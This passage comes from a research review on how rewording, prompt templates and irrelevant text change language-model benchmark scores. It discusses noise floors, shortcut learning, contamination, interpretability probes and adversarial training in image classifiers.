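| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

On MATH, the original scoring program was as stable as the judge because it recognises different ways of writing the same formula. Better scoring therefore doesn't have to involve a language model. The effect also appears with an earlier model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023. The judge cut its standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so the older scoring had missed many right answers.

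Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for total scores but much weaker for individual questions. Across the six benchmarks, only 73% of questions kept the same result in all 12 templates, which they describe as minimal variation. The other 27% were right with some templates and wrong with others. They had turned off random sampling, so chance in the model's choice of words can't explain the changes. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's total score hardly moved, the result changed at least once for 7 of the 50 questions.

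The 88% figure for SimpleQA is also less reassuring than it looks, because most of the agreement is probably on wrong answers. GPT-4.1-mini got only about 16% of the questions right when Faghih and colleagues tested it. The MATH figure may overstate the effect of the template, since Hua and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt.

Their study also doesn't show what happens when the question itself changes, because every template contained the same question. Scoring is a smaller concern in the paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues, because the models wrote their own answers. It is a larger concern in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, which took the most probable single token as the answer, although it used the same template for every wording.

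### Rewording the answer options

Likelihood scoring can also underrate a model that knows an answer but gives a low probability to the exact words in the key. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by training small models on different versions of the same documents. One model learned from the English originals, and another from English text machine-translated into Spanish and back. The two should know much the same things, but the first scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy and the second 70.0%. On HellaSwag, the scores were 44.5% and 40.1%.

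Their method, ParaEval, has a language model write about five alternative wordings of every option, right and wrong. Each option then gets the score of its most probable wording:

score of option i = max over its wordings a of log P(a | question)

The gap between the two models fell to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and on HellaSwag the model trained on back-translated text moved ahead by 1.3 points. Models trained on the Spanish translation and tested in Spanish had trailed the English models by up to 3.8 points, and ParaEval reduced those gaps to about half a point or less.

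Janeiro and colleagues also tried giving extra wordings to only some of the options. Accuracy on the ARC tests rose by about 8 to 14 points when only the correct answer could use its most probable wording, and fell by about 12 to 13 points when only the wrong options could. These figures exaggerate how often an unfamiliar phrase makes a model miss a question it could otherwise answer, because the highest of six scores is usually higher than a single score, which favors whichever side gets more wordings. With extra wordings for every option, the accuracy of the smallest English model fell by only about two points on ARC-Easy and three on HellaSwag.

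Taking the maximum tests whether a model recognises the answer in at least one form, much as any-wording accuracy does. Janeiro and colleagues note that an average over wordings would instead measure robustness. So a model can get a good ParaEval score and still be very sensitive to phrasing.

### Flips that chance produces

Chatbots normally choose each word at random according to its probability, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly 70% of the time, whatever the wording. Paraphrasing has no effect on this model at all. If a researcher asks each question once in its original wording and once as a paraphrase, the expected results are:

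| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 49 | 21 |
| Original wrong | 21 | 9 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, but 42 answers have flipped.

Many researchers keep only the questions that the model got right at first, because they want to know how often rewording makes a correct answer wrong. In this example they would keep 70 questions, and the model would get 21 of them wrong after rewording, so accuracy would appear to drop from 100% to 70%. They would have discarded the 21 questions on which the model improved. This is selection bias, since the researchers picked questions on which the model had been lucky and its luck then returned to normal. With five paraphrases, the model would fail at least one on 83% of the selected questions (1 − 0.7⁵). Any random variation in the answers would raise the failure rates in *Hallucination-R1* in the same way.

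The simplest check is to ask the original questions again. In the example, the model would also get 70% of the selected questions right on this second run, so the paraphrases did not lower its accuracy. Gourabathina and colleagues made a similar comparison with patients' messages. The variation between identical runs is called the noise floor, and only changes larger than this can be attributed to wording.

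Turning off random sampling removes this source of flips, but testing only questions the model first answered correctly can still mislead. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly in 70% of its possible wordings, and the benchmark happens to use one of those. Paraphrasing can then only lower the model's score on that question. Counting gains as well as losses, as Faghih and colleagues do, is fairer.

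Without random sampling, a model's output also doesn't show how close the decision was. If the model gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49%, it will choose the first every time until a change to the input makes the second more likely. Either a paraphrase or added text unrelated to the question might do this.

### Nonsense before the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the effect of such text. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words of three to eight random letters, such as "cfkywa" and "pufozu", excluding strings common in English. They combined these into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each and placed them before questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and two open-ended ones, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and SimpleQA.

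Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each benchmark. They answered every question 20 times without any added text and twice after each of the ten texts, which makes 20 answers in each condition. The main tests had reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. For question i, the effect of the nonsense is

Δᵢ = share of right answers with nonsense − share of right answers without it

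Zhang and colleagues summarise these effects over N questions with two measures:

- instability (INS) = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N
- worst-tail degradation (WTD) = −(average of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

Suppose the nonsense raises accuracy by 40 points on one question out of ten, lowers it by 40 on another and doesn't change the rest. The average change is zero, the instability is 8 points and the worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

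Both measures are usually above zero even if the nonsense has no effect. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time in both conditions, two sets of 20 answers will differ in accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. Chance inflates worst-tail degradation more, because that measure selects the questions on which the model happened to do badly.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise floor with a bootstrap, simulating 1,000 experiments in which the nonsense had no effect. For each experiment, they drew both sets of answers at random, with repeats allowed, from the answers the model had given without nonsense. They then subtracted the average INS and WTD of the simulated experiments from the measured values. All figures below are in percentage points.

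| Model and benchmark | Change in average accuracy | INS measured | INS noise floor | INS corrected | WTD measured | WTD noise floor | WTD corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 28.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, MMLU-Pro | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 |

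Noise accounted for about half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability on these benchmarks, and for two-thirds on HLE. After the correction for noise, GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models tested without reasoning. Mistral-Large-3 still lost about 50 points on its worst tenth of questions, so chance can't explain its results. Nonsense text could also raise scores, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 8.5 points on GPQA, with a corrected instability of 13.6.

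Subtracting the noise floor is only approximate, so Zhang and colleagues checked the results by using half of the answers to find the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. This kept bad luck in the first half from inflating the measured loss. The figures for MMLU-Pro were slightly higher with this method, at 12.0 for GPT-5.5 and 51.8 for Mistral-Large-3.

### Different models, different questions

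The nonsense affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, its effects on any two models had an average correlation of 0.00. Noise can push a correlation towards zero, but when the researchers split one model's answers into two random halves, the effects in the halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87. They calculate that even with this noise, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have measured at least 0.22.

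If certain questions were confusing in themselves, different models should have had trouble with the same ones. Zhang and colleagues also had three models flag ambiguous questions, and found that ambiguity did not predict how much GPT-5.4's accuracy changed. The model's own uncertainty predicted it modestly, with a correlation of 0.21 when the researchers used separate answers to measure uncertainty and change. The relationship had looked strong at first, but they had used the same answers for both measurements, so the two shared noise. Uncertainty barely predicted whether accuracy would go up or down.

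Random web pages and unrelated questions with answers also caused instability. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a noticeable effect, which is relevant to paraphrase because it is also a short change. However, there was little overlap between the questions affected by short and long texts. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 and 10,000 tokens had a correlation of 0.08.

### Reasoning and training

Letting a model reason before it answers reduces both instability and worst-tail degradation. For GPT-5.4, even a low reasoning setting sharply lowered both on MMLU-Pro. More reasoning did not consistently help further, and going from medium to high effort did not lower worst-tail degradation for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The gains on SimpleQA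 were smaller (3.1 to 1.7 and 11.8 to 7.6). Reasoning also helped the Qwen3 models less on that benchmark.

On MMLU-Pro, most of the new errors GPT-5.4 made with the nonsense added were slips in calculation. One question was 22 / 2 + 9. Without the nonsense, GPT-5.4 first wrote 19, then worked it out and corrected itself to 20. With the nonsense, it again wrote 19, but then claimed that 11 + 9 = 19. It gave an answer before doing the arithmetic in both cases, so it was close to a mistake even without the nonsense.

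Zhang and colleagues also followed OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. Instability emerged during pretraining, as the model's accuracy rose. Instability jumped at the start of midtraining, a later stage with a different mix of data, then settled at a lower level. Training on example conversations made the model much less stable but changed its accuracy only slightly. The next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, raised both accuracy and instability.

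Other models changed in the same direction. The chat version of Google's Gemma 4 12B was far more accurate on MMLU than the base version (78.5% compared with 58.5%), but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points instead of 24.5. For these local models, the researchers measured the probability of the correct option instead of sampling answers, so there was no sampling noise to subtract. However, a more confident model gives more extreme probabilities, which can move further when an answer flips. A model that is still guessing also has little accuracy to lose. Part of the rise in instability may therefore come from growing confidence and ability rather than greater sensitivity to the input.

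### A control for paraphrase studies

Putting nonsense before an unchanged question produces the same pattern of offsetting gains and losses that Faghih and colleagues found with paraphrases. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA fell by 0.9 points when Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions, and by 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues put nonsense before questions from a slightly different version of the test. The pattern alone therefore can't show that a model depends on familiar phrasing.

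A better study would also repeat each question exactly and test it with a few irrelevant words added. Suppose that 5% of answers flip when the question is repeated, 9% when irrelevant words are added and 12% when it is paraphrased. Rewording itself would then account for roughly three of the 12 percentage points. Without these comparisons, users could still conclude from the 12% flip rate that the answers are unreliable, but they would not know why.

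Such a control would not explain every result. Nonsense text barely changed most models' average accuracy, but every model Faghih and colleagues tested lost accuracy on the reworded GSM8K problems. Random flips between right and wrong answers should roughly cancel out, so a consistent loss needs another explanation, such as meaning drift or contamination.

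## Evidence from training data and model internals on the cause

A model that loses accuracy on reworded questions may have relied on something the rewording removed, such as a telltale word or the exact text of a published test question. Researchers have looked for such causes in training data and inside the networks. Some have found only correlations, such as higher accuracy on more common wording. Others changed the training data, a word in the question, or part of the network, and checked whether the answers changed. This is better evidence of a cause, as long as nothing else changed at the same time.

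### Words that give away the label

SNLI is one of the sentence-pair tasks that TextFooler attacked. Paid workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) showed that the workers' wording left clues to the label, such as "nobody" in many of the contradictions. A classifier that saw only the second sentence got about two-thirds of the labels right, although the labels describe how the two sentences relate.

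A model can learn such clues instead of the task. Rewording a text can remove them without changing its meaning, so they are a textual version of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described in images.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested for a related shortcut in 2019 with a set of sentence pairs called HANS. The shortcut is to predict that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all of its words appear in the first. That works on most ordinary examples, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT and other models that did well on the standard test mostly failed on pairs like this. Because the pairs were built to make the shortcut fail, the results are more direct evidence of what the models were doing than a correlation would be.

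A chatbot learns from far more varied text than these single-task models did, so its shortcuts, if it has any, are probably harder to find. *Hallucination-R1* looked for simple differences between the paraphrases that made Qwen2.5-3B fail and those that did not. The paraphrases that caused failures were slightly longer and grammatically more complex on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Length and complexity therefore explain few of the failures. Particular words or phrases could still explain some of them.

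### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A shortcut can also involve grammar. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. A model that has seen this pattern mostly in geography questions might use it to guess what kind of answer to give. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning. A model still answered "France". This is weak evidence on its own, since a model may connect Paris with France in any sentence.

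Shaib and colleagues therefore built training data in which they controlled the link between pattern and subject:

1. They took pairs of names from Wikipedia facts, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. The data covered 17 kinds of fact.
2. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague, so that it gave no hint of the subject. For countries, one version was "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".
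3. They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples. These models had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text.
4. They tested whether the models could complete the pairs, first with the pattern used for that kind of fact and then with a pattern from a different subject.

They also varied the words. The synonym version kept the pattern and roughly the meaning. The antonym version kept the pattern but reversed the meaning of key words, and the random version kept only the parts of speech. The paraphrase kept the meaning but used a different pattern. The table shows the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned models.

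| Wording | 1B, own pattern | 1B, swapped | 7B, own pattern | 7B, swapped | 13B, own pattern | 13B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

Swapping the pattern while keeping the training words lowered the models' accuracy by 41 to 54 points, while replacing those words with antonyms lowered it by at most 3. If the models had only memorised which names belong together, the swap should have made little difference. The pattern alone isn't enough, however, since accuracy was low with random words.

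The last row is the most relevant to paraphrase. When the researchers reworded the sentence but kept the subject, accuracy fell by 40 points in the smallest model, 17 in the middle one and 10 in the largest. Larger models were more robust to ordinary rewording, but not to a swapped pattern.

The vague wording makes the swap harder to interpret. If the training data includes both a person's birthplace and occupation, a sentence that only says the person "has an association with" something doesn't indicate which is wanted, so the pattern is the only useful clue. A model that gave the occupation after seeing the occupation pattern would be following its training correctly, but would be marked wrong if the test's answer was the birthplace. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on a sentence pattern when the data makes it informative, but not that they would follow the pattern when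 the words make a different meaning clear. Training another copy on the same facts, with the patterns shuffled across subjects, would show how much of the loss comes from the link between pattern and subject.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained, using templates from FlanV2, a public set of instructions and answers. On tweets labelled by sentiment, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms was 85% for what they call in-domain templates and 48% for cross-domain ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 100% to 44%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

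But this test counts a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it did not. A synonym version is nearly the same prompt, so the model will usually do better with synonyms of templates that already worked. The same difference in scores would appear if some templates were just unclear, whatever subject the model associated them with. The groups also seem to be small, since all of Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores on this task are multiples of one-sixth. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

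### Common and uncommon wording

Even without a link to any subject, a model might simply handle wording better if it has seen similar wording often. Few companies publish their training data, so Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, measured familiarity with perplexity, which is

exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

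A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and unexpected wording raises perplexity. Searching for the prompts directly was not much use, because only 9 of 108 prompts for one task appeared word for word in the training data of OPT, a family of models from Meta.

For each task, Gonen and colleagues wrote a few prompts, used GPT-3 and machine translation to produce around 100 or more variants, and compared each prompt's perplexity with its accuracy. The table gives the correlations for the largest OPT model and for Bloom, a model of about the same size. A negative number means more familiar prompts did better.

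| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom-176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

With two smaller OPT models included, 16 of the 28 correlations between prompt perplexity and accuracy were negative and statistically significant. One, for film reviews with the smallest model, was significantly positive. Choosing low-perplexity prompts raised accuracy by about two points on average, so the link has limited practical use.

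The prompts differed in more than familiarity. On AG News, OPT-175B was right 40.9% of the time with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Each prompt ended with a list of possible labels. The second question asks for a label, so it leads naturally into the list, while the first could be answered with a whole sentence. Fitting the list well may both lower a prompt's perplexity and raise its accuracy.

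Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, changed the familiarity of the wording on purpose. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each GSM8K problem in common words and ten in rarer ones. The researchers then scored each version by the geometric mean of its word frequencies:

frequency of a sentence = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

Here f₁ to f_K are the frequencies of its K words in general text. They kept the most and least common versions of each problem only if all three annotators were sure that both meant the same as the original. Of 1,319 problems, 738 passed. The table also includes results for a set of common-sense questions.

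| Model | Maths, rare words | Maths, common words | Common sense, rare words | Common sense, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

The eight-point gap in mathematics is large, and the annotators' checks make meaning drift a less likely explanation than in most studies of machine paraphrases. But Lu and colleagues report that, across three models, every problem a model solved in rare words was also solved in common words. This is surprising because other studies find changes in both directions. It is also odd that DeepSeek-V3 scored 17 points below the much smaller Llama model on both versions, which could mean that the prompt or the marking lowered its score.

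The rare versions were also harder to read, averaging 6.4 on a scale that estimates the school grade needed to understand a text, compared with 4.4 for the common versions. Their sentence structure was somewhat more complex too. The apparent effect of frequency could therefore be due to difficulty. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) offers some evidence against this, having found no link between the complexity of a prompt and performance on the task.

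Lu and colleagues controlled for sentence structure in a translation test. In 144 pairs whose sentence trees had the same depth, the version with more common wording still scored 4.8 points higher on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. But the reference is a translation of the original sentence, so a faithful translation of a version full of rare words would naturally share fewer words with it.

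Logic problems can be made less familiar without changing the reasoning they require. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) kept the logical structure of its problems but replaced the content with invented words, as in "Neva is balaring a montery". Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but it did not reliably predict how well the models did. In Lin and colleagues' dialect study, unfamiliar wording also couldn't fully explain the lower scores. Familiar wording probably helps on some tasks, but perplexity is too crude to predict which rewording will make a model fail.

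### Test questions seen in training

Contamination is a narrower form of familiarity, in which a model has memorised a test question and may lose that advantage when the wording changes. Older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data, so rewording should lower scores on them more. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested this by counting, for each of its six benchmarks, how many models did better on the original wording than on most mixtures of paraphrases. The correlation between this count and the benchmark's release date was −0.33. That is in the expected direction, but with six benchmarks the correlation would have to be about −0.8 to be statistically significant, and the paper offers contamination only as a conjecture.

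The comparison was unlikely to detect contamination anyway. The benchmarks appeared between 2017 and 2020 and nearly all of the models in 2023 or 2024, so even the newest benchmark, MMLU, had already been public for years. The researchers also found similar variability on questions from the benchmarks' training and test sets. Developers may legitimately train on the training sets, so a difference would have supported the theory. But if the models had seen both sets, the lack of a difference is hard to interpret.

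Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, compared sentences that models had seen in training with sentences they could not have seen. Half came from medical abstracts in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and half from abstracts published after the models were trained. GPT-4o-mini wrote five paraphrases of each sentence. The models had to decide whether a sentence claimed a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

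Six of the seven models had trained on the Pile. Their accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points between seen and unseen sentences, and by at most 1.3 points between originals and paraphrases. Their answers were no more consistent across paraphrases of seen sentences than of unseen ones. Given an original sentence and its paraphrases, they picked the original 24.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

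This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks, because the models could barely do the task. The six scored between 17.5% and 25.1%, while random guessing among four options would give 25% and always answering "no relationship" would have given about 42% on the original sentences. If the models were guessing, a change in wording would not be expected to lower their accuracy. The training data also contained only the sentences, not the labels, so remembering a sentence would not have given a model the answer, whereas in a contaminated benchmark the question and answer usually appear together. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues add that reliable memorisation may take more than 100 repetitions of a text.

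The one sign that wording mattered was that the three Pythia models were less certain on paraphrases than on originals. They spread their probabilities more evenly over the options, though they were no less accurate.

A more direct test is to add the questions to the training data deliberately. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it scored close to GPT-4 on the original tests. Memorising one wording of a question can therefore help a model answer another. This weakens the idea that rewording a test removes the benefit of contamination, and a small drop in score after rewording doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated. How much of the benefit transfers between wordings probably depends on how many times, and in how many wordings, the question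 appeared in the training data.

### Old answers to changed questions

If models recognise familiar questions instead of reading them closely, they should sometimes give the old answer after an edit changes the correct one. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested this with 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a public practice site. Claude Sonnet 4 made up to ten successive edits to each problem, changing one key word each time, for example from "max" to "min". Six models wrote programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran these on the tests for the original problem to see which programs had solved that problem.

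The median pass rate was 46% with the original function name and fell to 34% when the researchers replaced it with a neutral placeholder. Since they changed only the name, the drop shows that the name affected the answers, but the models weren't necessarily wrong to use it. If a function name still describes a maximum and the text now specifies a minimum, a sensible programmer might suspect a typo in the text.

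The remaining 54% also doesn't measure how often models solved the new problem. A program can fail the old tests because it solves the new problem or because it is wrong, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. Tests written for each edited problem would separate these cases. Some edits may not have changed the correct output, in which case a correct program would still pass the old tests. In one place, the paper says pass rates rose without the function names, but its figures show that they fell.

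Ismailov and Asanova also deleted text from the problems in steps, removing a tenth of what remained each time. Even after they had deleted most of the description, the median pass rate was above 85% with the function name and 65% without it. What is left of such a description rarely specifies the problem completely, so the models must have filled in the rest from the remaining clues and what they knew about similar problems. This is stronger evidence of recognition than the results of the single-word edits.

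Reasoning models did no better at noticing changed words. With the names hidden, they solved the old problem 1.6 points more often than their ordinary counterparts, a difference that could be due to chance. Recognizing an old problem would help a model with most paraphrases, because the old answer is still right. It would hurt only if the model failed to recognize the problem in its new wording or mistook it for another. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

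### Reading the layers of a network

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. After the last layer, a final step turns the list for the last token into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers have several ways of finding out what the list contains halfway up the stack:

- The logit lens applies the final step early, to see which token the model would choose if it stopped at that layer.
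- A linear probe is a small formula, trained separately, that tries to predict something from the numbers, such as how many words a list contains.
- Ablation removes the output of one part of the network, or replaces it with an average, and then lets the model finish.

The logit lens and the probe show only that information is present in a model, which may never use it. Ablation intervenes on the model, so it can show whether a part affects the answer, though removing a part can also disturb the network in unrelated ways.

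*Hallucination-R1* used a version of the logit lens on questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly until they were reworded. At each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

D(ℓ) = log p(first token of the right answer) − log p(first token of the wrong answer)

A positive value means the layer favours the right answer. In one case the right answer was "Greek", and two paraphrases of the question led to the wrong answers "film" and "English". The later layers increasingly favoured "Greek" with the original wording, but shifted towards the wrong answer with each paraphrase.

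Some shift of this kind is unavoidable, because after the last layer the logit lens shows the model's actual output, which favours whatever the model answered. The change is informative because it came late instead of building up from the start. But the researchers show only a few cases, and readings from early layers are often unreliable because the lens applies a final step designed for the last layer. They also did not alter the later layers to see whether the right answer returned, so the cause could lie earlier.

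Another of their measurements has a similar weakness. They compared the network's internal numbers for each question and answer together, before and after rewording, and found larger differences when the model had failed. But when a paraphrase fails, the answer changes by definition, so the texts being compared already differ more.

### A model that miscounts

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) combines all three methods. Venkatesh asked models to count the word "apple", repeated ten times and separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

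Linear probes could predict the number of repetitions almost perfectly from the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, including those where the wrong answer appeared. Venkatesh concludes that the model encodes the count but fails to output it. However, the prompts were identical apart from the number of repetitions, so a longer list meant a longer prompt. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes detected prompt length, which a network represents anyway, and that the model never converted this into a count. Probes trained on prompts with varying amounts of other text could distinguish between these explanations.

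Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace the wrong answer to a late layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP block in layer 14 of 16, which processes each token's representation separately, changed the leading number from 12 to 8. The block produced 8 whether the list had 8 words or 15. In Llama-3.2-3B, a block in layer 26 of 28 set the answer to 14.

Venkatesh then disabled these blocks. He set the block's output to zero in the smaller model, and in the larger one he also tried replacing the output with its average on lists of different words.

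| Words in the list | 1B, normal | 1B, block set to zero | 3B, block set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Removing the block from the 1B model never produced a right answer. It made no difference with 9 to 11 words, and with 12 or more it replaced one wrong answer with another. So the block affects the output, but it isn't the only thing that keeps a correct count from reaching the output. The result for the 3B model is more convincing, since three of the six answers were right and the other three were off by one. However, this model had counted ten different words as 11, so the average that Venkatesh inserted may have pushed the answers towards 11.

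He also tried five wordings of the instruction on Llama-3.2-3B, with the list unchanged. The middle columns show the leading number in the logit lens before and after the late block.

| Wording | Before the block | After the block | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simplified | 8 | 8 | 8 |

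Rewording the instruction produced three different answers, two of them wrong. But the late block's effect doesn't account for which wordings worked. With both the original wording and "how many", the leading number before the block was 10 and the block pushed towards 14, though less strongly with "how many". With "tally", the leading number was still 8 after the block, yet the model answered 10. Venkatesh concludes that the trigger for the error lies earlier in the network.

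Changing the layout had a clearer effect. When he separated the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars, the 3B model counted correctly and the late block now pushed towards the right answer. None of these separators helped the other two models that had miscounted.

A researcher could find where the wording affects the answer by copying the activations from a run with "how many" into a run with the original instruction, one layer at a time. The earliest layer at which this reliably changed the answer from 14 to 10 would show by what point the network had encoded the relevant difference.

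## Experiments that try to make models robust

Trying to fix a model's failures also tests explanations of why it fails. If a language model fails because it depends on familiar phrasing, for example, training it on other phrasings should help. But a fix can also seem to work because it defeats one particular attack or changes something else about the model.

### Training on the worst change an attack can find

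Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues had already retrained small digit classifiers on adversarial examples. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into what is now the standard method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Instead of making the loss small on the images as they are, adversarial training makes it small on the worst allowed version of each image:

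min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the method approximates it with many small steps, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD):

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x(t)) )

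Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes a value more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, ε is 8 levels and α is 2. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, its value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the slope changes sign at 104, the next step lowers the value to 102, whereas the one-step attack would have gone straight to 108.

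After the last attack step, training updates the network's parameters using the altered image. With ten attack steps per update, training takes roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual. Mądry's group found that it also takes a bigger network, because a boundary that resists attacks can be much more complicated than one that only separates ordinary images.

RobustBench lists the results of this approach on CIFAR-10. Its best network comes from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who added 300 million synthetic images to the training data.

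| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack (up to 8 levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the network by Bartoldson and colleagues as number one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the best accuracy under attack in the RobustBench ranking is only 42.66%.

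Adversarial training works, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared hardened networks with the published accuracy of ordinarily trained ones. Where he could match the exact architecture, the hardened networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Some of the hardened networks had extra training images that their counterparts lacked, so the true loss of accuracy may be larger.

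The theory of non-robust features predicts this loss of accuracy, because a network that stops using fragile but informative patterns has less information to use. A shortage of data or network capacity would also explain it. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues is only about a point below the ordinary one in the table, which suggests that more data and a larger network can recover much of the lost accuracy.

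The protection is also narrow. A network that resists small changes to pixels hasn't necessarily learned to ignore everything that a person would ignore. The older RobustBench guide on ecosyste.ms reports results for four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the standard corruptions, such as blur and noise.

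### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training was among the defences that did not rely on this method.

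One simple defense rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based search fails. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by running the real network, rounding included, but calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. Biggio and colleagues had found the same problem with malware detectors, which at first looked secure because small changes to the input barely changed their scores.

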